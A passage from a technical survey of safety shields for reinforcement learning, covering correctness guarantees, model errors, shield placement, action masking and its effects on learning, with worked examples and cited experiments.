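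Other methods can change more than the list of obstacles. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes most shields for treating their model of the environment as fixed and correct. Its software repairs the specification during the run and computes a new shield from the repaired version. The specifications are in GR(1), a restricted class of temporal-logic formulas that can include liveness conditions.

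The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also enforces liveness. It marks certain actions as progress towards a goal. Each time the agent could take one of these actions in a state but does not, the shield raises their probability, until the agent takes one. A parameter that the user can adjust during the run controls how quickly the probability rises.

Users can also add rules while the agent is running, or remove an action that a motor failure has made unavailable. When users add a rule, the guarantee holds only if the agent is in the winning region for the old and new rules combined at that moment. Many robots can retrace their paths and so can reach new goals from any safe position, but a new obstacle may already be too close to avoid.

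## What the shield guarantees and how a wrong model breaks the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about the shields this computation produces. Under the correctness theorem, the shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. Under the minimal-interference theorem, the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Both theorems are relative to the rule and the model that the engineers wrote.

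### Why no run breaks the rule

The proof of correctness follows the game step by step. The game starts in the winning region W, because otherwise the software would have returned no shield. From there, the shield allows only actions that keep the game in W, and at least one such action always exists, so the game never leaves W.

Every state in W belongs to W₀, the set of states in which either the agent has kept the rule or the environment has left the model. A violation therefore cannot occur before the step in which the environment leaves the model. If the model is sound, the real environment by definition never leaves it, so the rule holds throughout the run.

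This argument does not depend on the learner, so the theorem holds for a trained neural network, an untrained one that acts at random, and even an agent that tries to crash. It also holds however slowly learning converges.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent achieves anything. A car that stands still 30 cells from the cliff satisfies G ¬crash. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* uses shields that also block actions after which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching its goals. The agent can then reach its goals from every state it visits, but nothing forces it to pursue them.

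### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment from the model, an MDP in which every continuation the model permits at a given step is equally likely. Any finite sequence of events the model permits can therefore occur in this MDP.

The shield blocks an action only if a hostile environment could then force a violation of the safety rule. Such a violation takes finitely many steps, so in the constructed MDP it has a probability above zero however the agent continues. Given the model and the run so far, this MDP could be the real environment, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee the rule.

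For the cliff car, the constructed MDP is a road on which every move slips with probability 1/2. If the car accelerates from speed 2 at d = 9 and then brakes as hard as it can, three slips in a row take it over the edge, which happens one time in eight. On a real road where one move in a thousand slips, the same crash would happen one time in a billion, but the shield would still block the acceleration.

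"Minimal" interference can therefore still be extensive. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that such a shield may block most actions, because even a tiny chance of a later violation counts against an action.

### When the model leaves something out

Suppose the engineers leave slipping out of the car's model. Solving the game again gives smaller minimum distances.

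| Speed after the action | Allowed from, if the model has no slipping | Allowed from, if the model has slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d = 1 | d = 1 |
| 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
| 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 |
| 3 | d = 7 | d = 10 |

With the no-slip model, the shield allows the car to accelerate from speed 2 at d = 7. If the car never slips, it moves 3 cells, then brakes and moves 2, then 1, and stops one cell from the edge. But if it slips on the first move, it ends up at d = 3 with speed 3 and will go over the edge even if it never slips again. Coasting or accelerating takes it over immediately. Braking takes it to d = 1 with speed 2, and the next move, at speed 1 or more, takes it over.

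The shield is still correct for the environment the engineers described. One missing event is enough to make the model unsound, and the correctness theorem then no longer applies to the real car.

The GR(1) paper tested this kind of error in the game *Seaquest*. Its shield came from a model in which the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water. This was true in training, and the shielded agent never ran out of oxygen. In the test, the oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached a certain level, and the success rate with the unchanged shield dropped from 100% to zero. Two learning methods that use no shield, and instead limit a separate safety cost, still kept the oxygen rule in the test because their very cautious policies left a margin that happened to cover the change. They scored only about 20 points. In the paper's other experiment, with a mine pump, both methods failed almost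 completely once the environment changed.

### When the model allows too much

Now suppose the model includes slipping but the real road never slips. The shield prevents the car from accelerating at speed 2 when d is 7, 8 or 9, although the car would have stopped in time. The agent loses some reward, but the rule holds.

An error in this direction is hard to notice from a run. If the model allows slips but none ever occur, every observation is still consistent with the model. A long record without slips is evidence that the road isn't slippery, but how long the record must be before engineers can drop slipping from the model is a statistical question.

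Engineers can win back some of the lost freedom with a more detailed model. What they gain depends on how much the added detail restricts the future:

- Suppose the car has a sensor for wet road, only wet road is slippery, and a road is either wet or dry along its whole length. On a dry road, the car may accelerate from speed 2 at d = 7.
- If the sensor covers only the next move, the rest of the road may still be wet. The car moves exactly 3 cells and must then be able to stop on a wet road from speed 3, which takes 6 cells. It may accelerate from d = 9, a gain of one cell.
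- If the car slips at most once in any three consecutive moves, it covers at most 7 cells before it stops, so it may accelerate from d = 8.

Each detail also enlarges the model. A wet-or-dry label doubles the number of states. To apply the limit on slips, each state must also record whether the car last slipped one move ago, two moves ago or earlier, which multiplies the number of states by up to three.

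A more detailed model also depends on more assumptions about the world, and any of them can be false. If the sensor misses a wet patch, or the car slips twice in a row, the refined model is unsound even though the crude one was sound. Alshiekh and colleagues note that it is hard to obtain models of physical environments that are both faithful and precise.

### Noticing that the model has failed

The game counts as won once the environment leaves the model, so the shield then allows every action for the rest of the run. It may therefore allow an unsafe action when the agent could still save itself. Suppose a car with the no-slip shield accelerates from speed 2 at d = 10 and slips, which puts it at d = 6 with speed 3. Braking would save it, even if it slipped on every following move. But the model has no way to get from d = 10 to d = 6 in one step, so the shield now also allows coasting. Coasting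 takes the car to d = 3 with speed 3, where braking can no longer save it. The shield gives no warning, and from outside it looks as if it had found nothing to correct.

The hardware shields of Bloem and colleagues work in the same way. The user can declare properties that the circuit is already known to satisfy. One bit in the shield's memory records whether those properties have ever failed, and after a failure the shield may output anything. The synthesis software uses this freedom to find smaller shields.

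Adding an alarm takes almost no extra work, since the shield already runs the model's automaton and only has to report when that automaton leaves its safe states. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the automaton leaves those states as soon as no continuation fits the model.

The alarm still comes only after a slip. With the no-slip shield, the car has room to stop when a slip at d = 10 triggers the alarm, but after a slip at d = 7 the crash is already unavoidable. At d = 2, the shield allows a car at speed 2 to brake to speed 1, and a slip on that move takes the car over the edge, so the alarm comes at the same time as the crash. Coarse labels delay detection further, because a slip far from the edge may go unnoticed if the only labels are "near the edge" and "far from it".

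### Getting back to a guarantee

If the label shows the full state, the simplest response is to restart the game from the agent's current state. The restarted shield regains its guarantee if that state is in its winning region and the environment follows the model from then on. At d = 6 and speed 3, a restarted no-slip shield allows only braking, which is the right action. Restarting does not help after a slip at d = 7.

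Engineers can also prepare several models in advance. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of candidate models, each with a proof that its control program is safe. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. At every step, runtime monitors check whether each candidate is consistent with what just happened, and the software discards those that are not. One version of the algorithm favors actions that are likely to rule out a candidate, because a smaller set allows the agent more actions.

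Suppose the cliff car has two candidate models, one in which every move slips and one in which none does. At first it may accelerate from speed 2 only at d = 10. One move without a slip eliminates the slippery candidate and lowers this distance to 7. The guarantee requires an accurate model among the candidates. If moves slip only occasionally, one normal move followed by one slip eliminates both candidates, and the slip may come just after the shield has lowered the distance. Adding the usual slippery model, in which each move may or may not slip, would restore safety, but no move on this road could eliminate that candidate, so the distance would stay at 10.

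The GR(1) paper's software, by contrast, changes the model during the run. The paper's example is a mine pump that must run in the step after high water, to prevent flooding, and must be off in the step after methane, to prevent an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both conditions.

A checker detects the event and pauses the agent. The software then weakens the model until it permits what has just happened, and tests whether a shield still exists. If not, it weakens the rule too. In this case, the new rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The paper proves that a shield exists for the repaired specification, that the repaired model permits everything the old one did, and that the agent's current state is in the new winning region. The agent can therefore continue, but with a weaker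 guarantee, because the mine may now flood while methane is present. Nobody has to approve the change, although engineers can read the new formula afterwards.

In ten training runs on the mine pump, agents with this adaptive shield always succeeded, both in training and after high water and methane began to coincide. A fixed shield for both conditions, which allowed every action when none satisfied them, succeeded in training but never afterwards. Success meant satisfying the repaired rule, which the fixed shield was not built to enforce. The fixed shield's reward was slightly better, at −747 against −765. According to the paper, the repair step could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. Some systems, such as a car sliding towards a cliff, can't pause while software computes a new shield.

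### Handing control back after a correction

In the work on hardware shields, "recovery" instead means that the original design regains control over its output, while the rule holds throughout. Returning control can be difficult because the shield has no record of what the design's output should have been after an error. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns the highway green as well. The intended output may have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. Bloem and colleagues' shield corrects the output and then tracks both possibilities until later outputs show which was intended. For the traffic light, it never has to deviate beyond the step in which the error occurs. For a circuit that shares a data bus between components, the shields had to deviate for at most one or two steps. Computing them took between 0.1 seconds and four minutes in six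 of nine cases and had not finished after an hour in the other three.

For some rules, there is no finite limit on how long the shield may have to overrule the design after a single error. Suppose a design must output either A forever or B forever, and it starts with an illegal C. The shield has to replace C with A or B. If it picks A, the design may output B from then on, and the shield must overrule it forever.

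*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a surveillance drone. A human operator gives orders, planning software turns them into waypoints, and a shield corrects waypoints that break a rule, such as the rule to leave a restricted zone within two steps. After a correction, the planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were where it had sent it. The drone may never catch up with this assumed position, so no shield can always guarantee to return control within a fixed number of steps. Where such a guarantee is possible, the paper's admissible shield provides it with the smallest possible number of steps. Elsewhere, it picks the correction that would end the deviation soonest if the operator's later commands helped, for instance by telling the drone to wait. It also handles further errors during recovery. A learning agent that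 observes the true state after each correction doesn't have the planner's problem, because it bases its next action on that state.

*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extends recovery to systems in which the exact timing of events matters. After a single temporary fault, its shields return control eventually or, in a stronger version, within a fixed time T. The guarantee holds only if the system's faults match a fault model that the engineers listed beforehand.

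## Placing the shield before or after the learning agent

Solving the game produces a list of allowed actions for every situation, and the shield is the program that applies these lists while the agent runs. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it in the learning loop. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and limits its choices, while a post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces unsafe choices. Both enforce the rule equally well, but they give the learner different data.

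### The two loops

With a preemptive shield, each step runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state of the environment, and the shield reads its label.
2. The shield looks up the allowed actions for its current game state and this label, and sends the list to the agent.
3. The agent picks an action from the list and sends it to the environment and the shield.
4. The environment executes the action and returns a reward and the next state. The shield uses the label and the action to move to its next game state.

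With a post-posed shield, the agent's choice is only a proposal:

1. The agent observes the state and sends a proposed action to the shield.
2. The shield reads the label and the proposal. It passes on a safe proposal unchanged and sends a safe substitute in place of an unsafe one.
3. The environment executes the action it receives. The agent gets the reward and the next state, and the shield reports which action it sent.
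4. The shield moves to its next game state, using the action it sent.

In both loops, the shield has to update its state with the executed action. Suppose the water tank's agent opens the valve and proposes shutting it one second later, but the shield keeps it open. If the shield recorded the proposed action, its game would continue as if the valve were shut, and its later decisions would be wrong.

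The learner also benefits from observing the shield's game state. When the tank holds 50 litres, for example, the shield allows a proposal to shut the valve if the valve has been open for three seconds, but not if it has been open for only one second. An agent that observes only the water level cannot tell these cases apart, so the same proposal seems to have random results.

### Masking a policy network

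Take the cliff car at d = 8 and speed 2. From there the shield allows coasting, which needs at least 6 cells, and braking, which needs 3, but not accelerating, which needs 10. The agent is a policy network, a neural network that computes a score z for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summed over all actions b

A preemptive shield for a network with a softmax output masks blocked actions by replacing their logits with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. The blocked actions then have a probability of practically zero, and the others keep their proportions. Suppose the network gives accelerating 0.6, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.1, and the shield blocks accelerating. Masking leaves 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for coasting and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for braking. By contrast, a post-posed shield that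 always substitutes coasting adds the 0.6 to coasting, which gives coasting 0.9 and leaves braking at 0.1.

| Action | Network alone | Preemptive shield | Post-posed shield, substitute: coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The mask keeps coasting three times as likely as braking, as in the network's original output, whereas the substitute makes it nine times as likely. Picking the substitute at random from the two allowed actions would give coasting a probability of 0.6 and braking 0.4. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice of substitute to the user and suggest a fixed action such as braking, the safest available action, or the safe action with the highest estimated return.

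Policy-gradient methods train the network by making actions with high returns more likely. After an action with return G, the update changes that action's logit by G(1 − π) and every other logit by −Gπ, where π is the probability of the action whose logit is being changed. Under the mask, coasting with G = 1 therefore changes the logit for coasting by +0.25 and the logit for braking by −0.25, and leaves the logit for accelerating unchanged. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, because for a given state the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

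One study tested masking in a small real-time strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. The masks excluded many commands that are meaningless under the game's rules, such as orders to an empty square, rather than dangerous ones. With masks, the agent reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. With a penalty for each invalid command instead, the best setting also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no setting averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps, where the agent rarely earned any reward to learn from.

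Value-based methods such as Q-learning, which estimate the return Q(s, a) of each action in each state, need to exclude blocked actions both when the agent chooses an action and when the update looks ahead to the next state s′. The update's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) takes this maximum only over the actions allowed in s′. Otherwise an untried, blocked action with an overly high initial estimate could make s′ look better than it is.

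### What to record when the shield replaces an action

After a replacement, the learner has one reward and two actions, the one it proposed and the one the environment executed. It can record any of the following:

- **The proposed action with the reward received.** For the learner, accelerating at d = 8 now simply means coasting. Krasowski and colleagues describe this as learning in a modified MDP, in which an unsafe action has the same effects and rewards as its substitute. The agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action if the substitute is good.
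- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The agent learns to avoid the proposal without ever having broken the rule. As with any penalty, though, nothing guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe proposals.
- **Only the executed action.** The agent learns the true result of coasting and nothing about accelerating. A Q-learning agent that starts with high estimates may keep proposing to accelerate, and so keep getting the substitute, even after it has learned that braking is better.

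When a shield placed after the agent replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues always update the agent on the action that was executed. For the action the agent proposed, they discuss assigning either a penalty or the reward that the executed action earned. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

The choice matters particularly for policy-gradient methods. Suppose coasting and braking both return exactly 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The update, averaged over the network's proposals, changes the three logits as follows.

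| Record | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, reward received | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposed action, minus 1 if replaced | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Executed action only | −0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |

The first row is right because the reward is the same whatever the agent proposes. The penalty discourages accelerating and divides the difference between the other actions in proportion to their probabilities. Recording only the executed action pushes the network strongly towards coasting just because the shield often substitutes it. Most implementations subtract an average return from G, which would cancel the push in this example. Even then, the formula would wrongly assume that the recorded actions come from the network's own probabilities, when the shield produced coasting 90% of the time.

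Huang and Ontañón measured the effect of a similar mismatch by drawing actions from the masked probabilities but updating the network as if there were no mask. This did little harm on the smaller maps. On the largest map, the agent needed 49% of its training steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) also found proper masking clearly better in the full version of the game.

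Krasowski and colleagues expect recording only the executed action to suit off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, better than on-policy methods, such as the popular proximal policy optimization (PPO). Off-policy methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, whereas on-policy methods assume that the current policy chose them. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates returns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, since that action earned the reward.

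When the policy is a neural network, penalties can also make an action less likely in states where it is useful. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, consider an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so each update there makes it less likely. Because the states share the network's weights, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has reached it. For policies that are linear in shared features, they prove that the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression from all updates so far.

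The theorem requires the invalid action to be strictly worse than some valid one, and a penalty on replaced proposals meets this requirement. A car that trains near the cliff early on could therefore learn not to accelerate on an open road. A mask avoids this because a blocked action gets no update.

### Ranked proposals

A post-posed shield can follow the agent's preferences more closely if the agent ranks several actions. The shield executes the first safe one and chooses a substitute only if none is safe. At d = 8, the car's agent might propose accelerating, then braking, then coasting, and the shield would brake because accelerating is unsafe.

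If the ranking includes every action, the shield never has to choose an action itself, because at least one action is safe in a winning state. If the agent also builds the ranking by repeatedly sampling from the remaining actions in proportion to their probabilities, coasting comes before braking 75% of the time, so the result is the same as with a mask.

Ranking several actions also lets a Q-learning agent learn more from each step. When all the proposed actions are unsafe, the agent can update its values for each of them as well as for the action executed instead. Alshiekh and colleagues used this method in two grid worlds, where a robot learned by tabular Q-learning. The robot made two updates when the shield replaced a single proposed action, and up to four when it ranked three actions.

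In the 9-by-9 grid with bombs, the shielded agent proposed three ranked actions and received penalties for corrected ones. It learned faster than the unshielded agents. In the 15-by-9 grid, the robot had to visit two coloured regions without hitting a wall or an opponent that circled the centre. The shielded agents in this grid proposed either one action or three ranked actions, with or without penalties for corrected actions. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the optimal path.

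Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why the penalty hurt in the larger grid. If the agent's state shows which actions are unsafe, a penalty cannot change which path is best, because the best path needs no unsafe proposals. The penalty may instead have hurt by changing how the agent explored. If the state does not show which actions are unsafe, the penalty may have lowered the value of moves that are unsafe only when the opponent is near. The 2017 experiment used a table of values in a small grid and compared only post-posed shields.

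### Replacement, projection and masking

In a broader comparison that includes continuous actions, such as a steering angle, Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Replacement substitutes any safe action for an unsafe one, projection substitutes the closest safe action, and masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

Suppose steering angles run from −10 to 10 degrees, only −4 to 4 is safe, and the agent proposes 8. Replacement might pick any angle from −4 to 4, and projection picks 4. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues scale the whole range down to the safe one, so 8 becomes 3.2. This also changes safe proposals, so 2 becomes 0.8. Their formula works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range.

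They tested these methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to hover in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds. Every shielded agent was safe throughout, while the unshielded ones violated the rule during training on the quadrotor task. On that task, averaged over the algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking, and the safety check intervened less often.

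Projection pushes actions to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes kept the software from finding a solution. Masking performed well with discrete actions, so its weaker average partly reflects the crude formula used for continuous actions. Earlier results are also mixed. In a cruise control study that Krasowski and colleagues review, masking learned slightly faster than projection.

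In the quadrotor task, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and it beat the average of the unshielded agents. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement can differ more from the proposed action and is therefore less likely to be an action the policy would have chosen.

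The result on penalties is the opposite of the one in the 15-by-9 grid. The newer experiment is much larger and uses neural networks, so it is the better guide for most current learners. But both of its tasks require the agent to keep a system near a fixed point, far from the safety limits, so avoiding blocked actions also helps with the task. A robot that has to get past an opponent may do better by staying close to the limits.

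### Which placement to use

A preemptive shield is the natural choice for a learner with discrete actions that accepts a mask. The action the learner chooses is always the one executed, so there is no question about what to record, and a precomputed shield can simply look up the mask. If actions must be checked during the run, a preemptive shield has to check all of them, while a post-posed shield with a fixed safe substitute has to check only the proposed action.

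An agent trained with a mask depends on it afterwards. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training lowers the probability of bad valid actions but not of masked ones. A masked action can therefore end up with a higher logit than a poor but safe one. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to about 17 on the largest map. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to also predict the mask, and it scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with true ones. Predicted masks don't guarantee safety, so a safe agent still needs the shield.

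A post-posed shield can protect a fixed policy without retraining. The policy doesn't learn from the shield's replacement actions, so only their quality matters. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield that waits until the last moment may cause oscillation at the edge of the safe region. The policy keeps steering towards the edge, and the shield keeps turning it back. If the policy's action scores are accessible, engineers can have the shield execute the highest-scoring safe action.

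A learner that is still training also needs a post-posed shield if nobody can change its code. Pranger and Könighofer provide one as a wrapper, software that sits between the agent and the environment and works with any learning algorithm, though they caution that corrections may bias the learning. The learner records its own proposed actions, which is the right record for an on-policy method. The wrapper also passes on the reward, so engineers can subtract a penalty there without changing the learner. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a constant penalty improved performance, but they note that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

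## How a shield changes exploration, convergence and the learned policy

A shield removes some of the agent's actions or changes their results, so the agent no longer learns in the original MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that learning still converges, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. The agent then finds the best policy the shield allows, which can be worse than the best safe policy. It often converges sooner than an unshielded agent, but its policy may be unsafe without the shield.

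### The shield and the environment as one MDP

The environment and the shield together form a product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and a shield game state q. With a preemptive shield, the agent can take only the actions the shield allows in (s, q). When it takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, and q, the label of s, and a determine the shield's next game state. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, as an MDP requires, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs of this kind also converges with the shield. Tabular Q-learning, for example, converges if its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. With a shield, it only has to keep trying the allowed actions.

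With a post-posed shield, the agent can still propose any action, but an unsafe proposal has the effects of the action the shield substitutes for it. The shield may choose the substitute at random, but Alshiekh and colleagues require the probabilities to stay the same throughout training. These probabilities may depend on the environment's state, the shield's state and the agent's ranking of actions.

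The argument carries over only a guarantee that the learning algorithm already has. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network, have no general convergence guarantee, so evidence of their convergence has to come from experiments.

### When the conditions fail

The learner has to observe q as well as s, or it mixes up situations that the shield treats differently. Suppose the tank's agent sees only the water level, and being at 50 litres has a value of 10 if the valve may shut but 6 if it has just opened. If half of the agent's visits to 50 litres are of each kind, it learns a value of 8. At 49 litres, it then opens the valve, which leads to the situation worth 6, instead of choosing an alternative worth 7. If the agent later switches the valve less often, so that only a tenth of its visits to 50 litres come just after an opening, the learned value rises to 9.6,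 although the tank has not changed.

Showing the learner the shield's state solves this and requires at most a modestly larger table. The tank's valve has six relevant histories, so the table needs six entries per water level and action instead of one. The cliff car's learner needs no extra information, because distance and speed already determine the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this is true whenever the rule can be checked separately at each step and the current label determines the state of the model.

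If the shield's substitute for an action changes over time, so does the value of proposing that action. This happens if the shield replaces acceleration with coasting in some weeks and braking in others, or if it picks the safe action with the highest estimated return, because the estimates change. A Q-learning agent avoids this problem by updating only the executed action and considering only allowed actions when it estimates future return. It then learns exactly as if it had chosen from the allowed actions.

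The shield may also change during training, for example because software is still learning which actions are safe. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the shield's decisions eventually stop changing, Q-learning still converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the final shield.

### The best policy the shield allows

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows when this policy is also the best safe one. Like a post-posed shield, a safety filter corrects unsafe actions, but it works directly on the original, often continuous, states instead of a finite abstraction. The paper's perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

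The proof compares the environment with and without the filter. Every policy that runs through the filter executes only safe actions, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter never alters a safe policy, so the best safe policy keeps its full return in the filtered environment. The optimal return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return without it. If training stops within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, the learned policy is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it still runs through the same filter.

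A shield computed from a coarse model is not perfect in this sense. With ten-litre bands, the tank's shield blocks the agent from opening the valve at 70 litres or above. If the heater is cheapest to run at 85 litres, the agent can fill the tank to that level, but once it shuts the valve, it must let the level fall below 70 before refilling. With one-litre bands, it could reopen the valve at any level up to 93 and stay close to 85. More training cannot produce this better policy, because it does not exist in the product MDP.

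Oh and colleagues require the risk of failure to be exactly zero, so even a perfect filter rules out any gain in reward that carries a tiny risk.

*ProSh* (2025) proves a related result for agents whose expected cost must stay within a budget. If the shield's cost estimates are wrong by at most Δ and the shield starts with a budget 2Δ larger than the real one, some shielded policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the real budget. Its cost can exceed the real budget by up to 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 0.102, about a hundred times Δ.

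### Fewer wasted episodes

The experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues compare learning with and without a shield in three settings beyond their grid worlds:

- **Driving.** A car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Its deep Q-network received the car's position and heading and chose one of eight directions. The car earned a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise one, and a crash brought a penalty and a restart. The unshielded car improved but was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed.
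- ***Seaquest*.** The network received only the screen images, while the shield, which kept its rules at no cost in score, read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers from the simulator.
- **Water tank.** The energy cost depended on the state of the tank and had several local minima, where a learner can get stuck. Two tabular methods, Q-learning and its on-policy relative SARSA, found the optimal policy with and without a post-posed shield, but they found it much sooner with one.

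The driving experiment suggests why a shield can speed up learning. Each crash ends a lap, so an unshielded beginner spends much of its time near the start of the lap. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured this effect in grid worlds where the agent sees only part of the state. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it survived for about 47 and reached the exit, so the learner received the reward for reaching the exit from the start of training.

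They also describe an environment with three regions. Region A is a safe dead end, every path through region B leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that picks a region at random enters B in a third of its episodes. A shield that enforces only safety blocks C, which raises the share to half. Carr and colleagues' shields also block dead ends, so every episode goes through B.

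A shield helps less when unsafe actions rarely end an episode. In another of their grids, an agent had to reach a door before a faster robot caught it. Collisions were unlikely even after actions the shield would have blocked. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield improved learning only marginally.

Oh and colleagues found a similar contrast with a simulated car and continuous actions, using five random seeds per method. One task rewarded driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, and the other reaching a goal among pillars. Their stricter filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. It prevented every violation in both tasks. On the circle, the filtered agent learned much faster than unfiltered agents and ended with a higher return. In the goal task it learned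 only slightly faster. They suggest that the shortest path often avoided the pillars anyway, so there was little unsafe exploration to remove.

### Results from Minigrid Safe

Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, makes such comparisons easier. It comes with Minigrid Safe, a set of small worlds based on the MiniGrid library. They added slippery tiles, "sticky" actions that may repeat by accident, and other characters that follow scripts such as "go to this cell" or "follow the red agent". Software translates each world into a PRISM model automatically, so the shield's model matches the environment by construction.

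The experiments covered two worlds, with results averaged over five runs per setting. All agents were trained with PPO, and the shielded agents also used an action mask. In the first world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. The shields blocked any move if the risk of ending in lava was above a set limit, even if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. With a limit of either 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

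In the second world, an opponent patrolled a fixed route. The shield allowed no risk and modeled the opponent as free to make the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and its reward stayed low. This worst-case model did not prevent learning, although it ruled out any route that was safe only because the patrol was predictable.

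These worlds favour shielding in the same way as the 2017 grids. TempestPy currently lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods.

### Lost rewards and lost information

A shield can also keep the agent away from states it would benefit from visiting. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat all its apples first or cut the other off. The shield blocked a turn if the risk of a collision within the next several steps was too high. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but those with a risk limit of 1% did slightly worse than those with a limit of 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake from eating an apple whenever there was a slight risk nearby, which gave the opponent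 time to finish its own apples.

A tabular learner that will always have the shield never needs the values of states the shield keeps it out of. Information about those states matters if the shield itself is supposed to improve. For example, a shield that blocks acceleration because the road might be slippery also keeps the agent from learning how the road behaves at that speed. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield with new data, so it has to consider exploration beyond the actions the shield currently allows. The paper describes this as a trade-off between safety and exploration.

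### Dependence on the shield

The missing information also matters if someone removes the shield. Suppose again that only steering angles from −4 to 4 degrees are safe and the shield replaces any other angle with the closest safe one. Proposals of 5, 8 and 10 degrees all become 4 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. The learner gets no signal that 10 is worse than 5, so nothing moves its proposals back towards the safe range. If the policy proposes 10 degrees after the shield is removed, the car will steer at 10 degrees.

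The *Snake* study measured how much its agents depended on the shield. It trained a reckless agent, rewarded for cutting off its opponent, in four ways, then had each version play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Two of the versions also received a penalty for every move the shield blocked.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, risk limit 1% | 698 | 906 |
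| Shield with penalties, risk limit 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, risk limit 50% | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one clearly performed best. Penalties reduced the shielded agents' dependence on the shield but did not remove it. The paper suggests that the danger is harder to learn because the penalty falls on moves that might lead to a collision later, not on the move that causes it.

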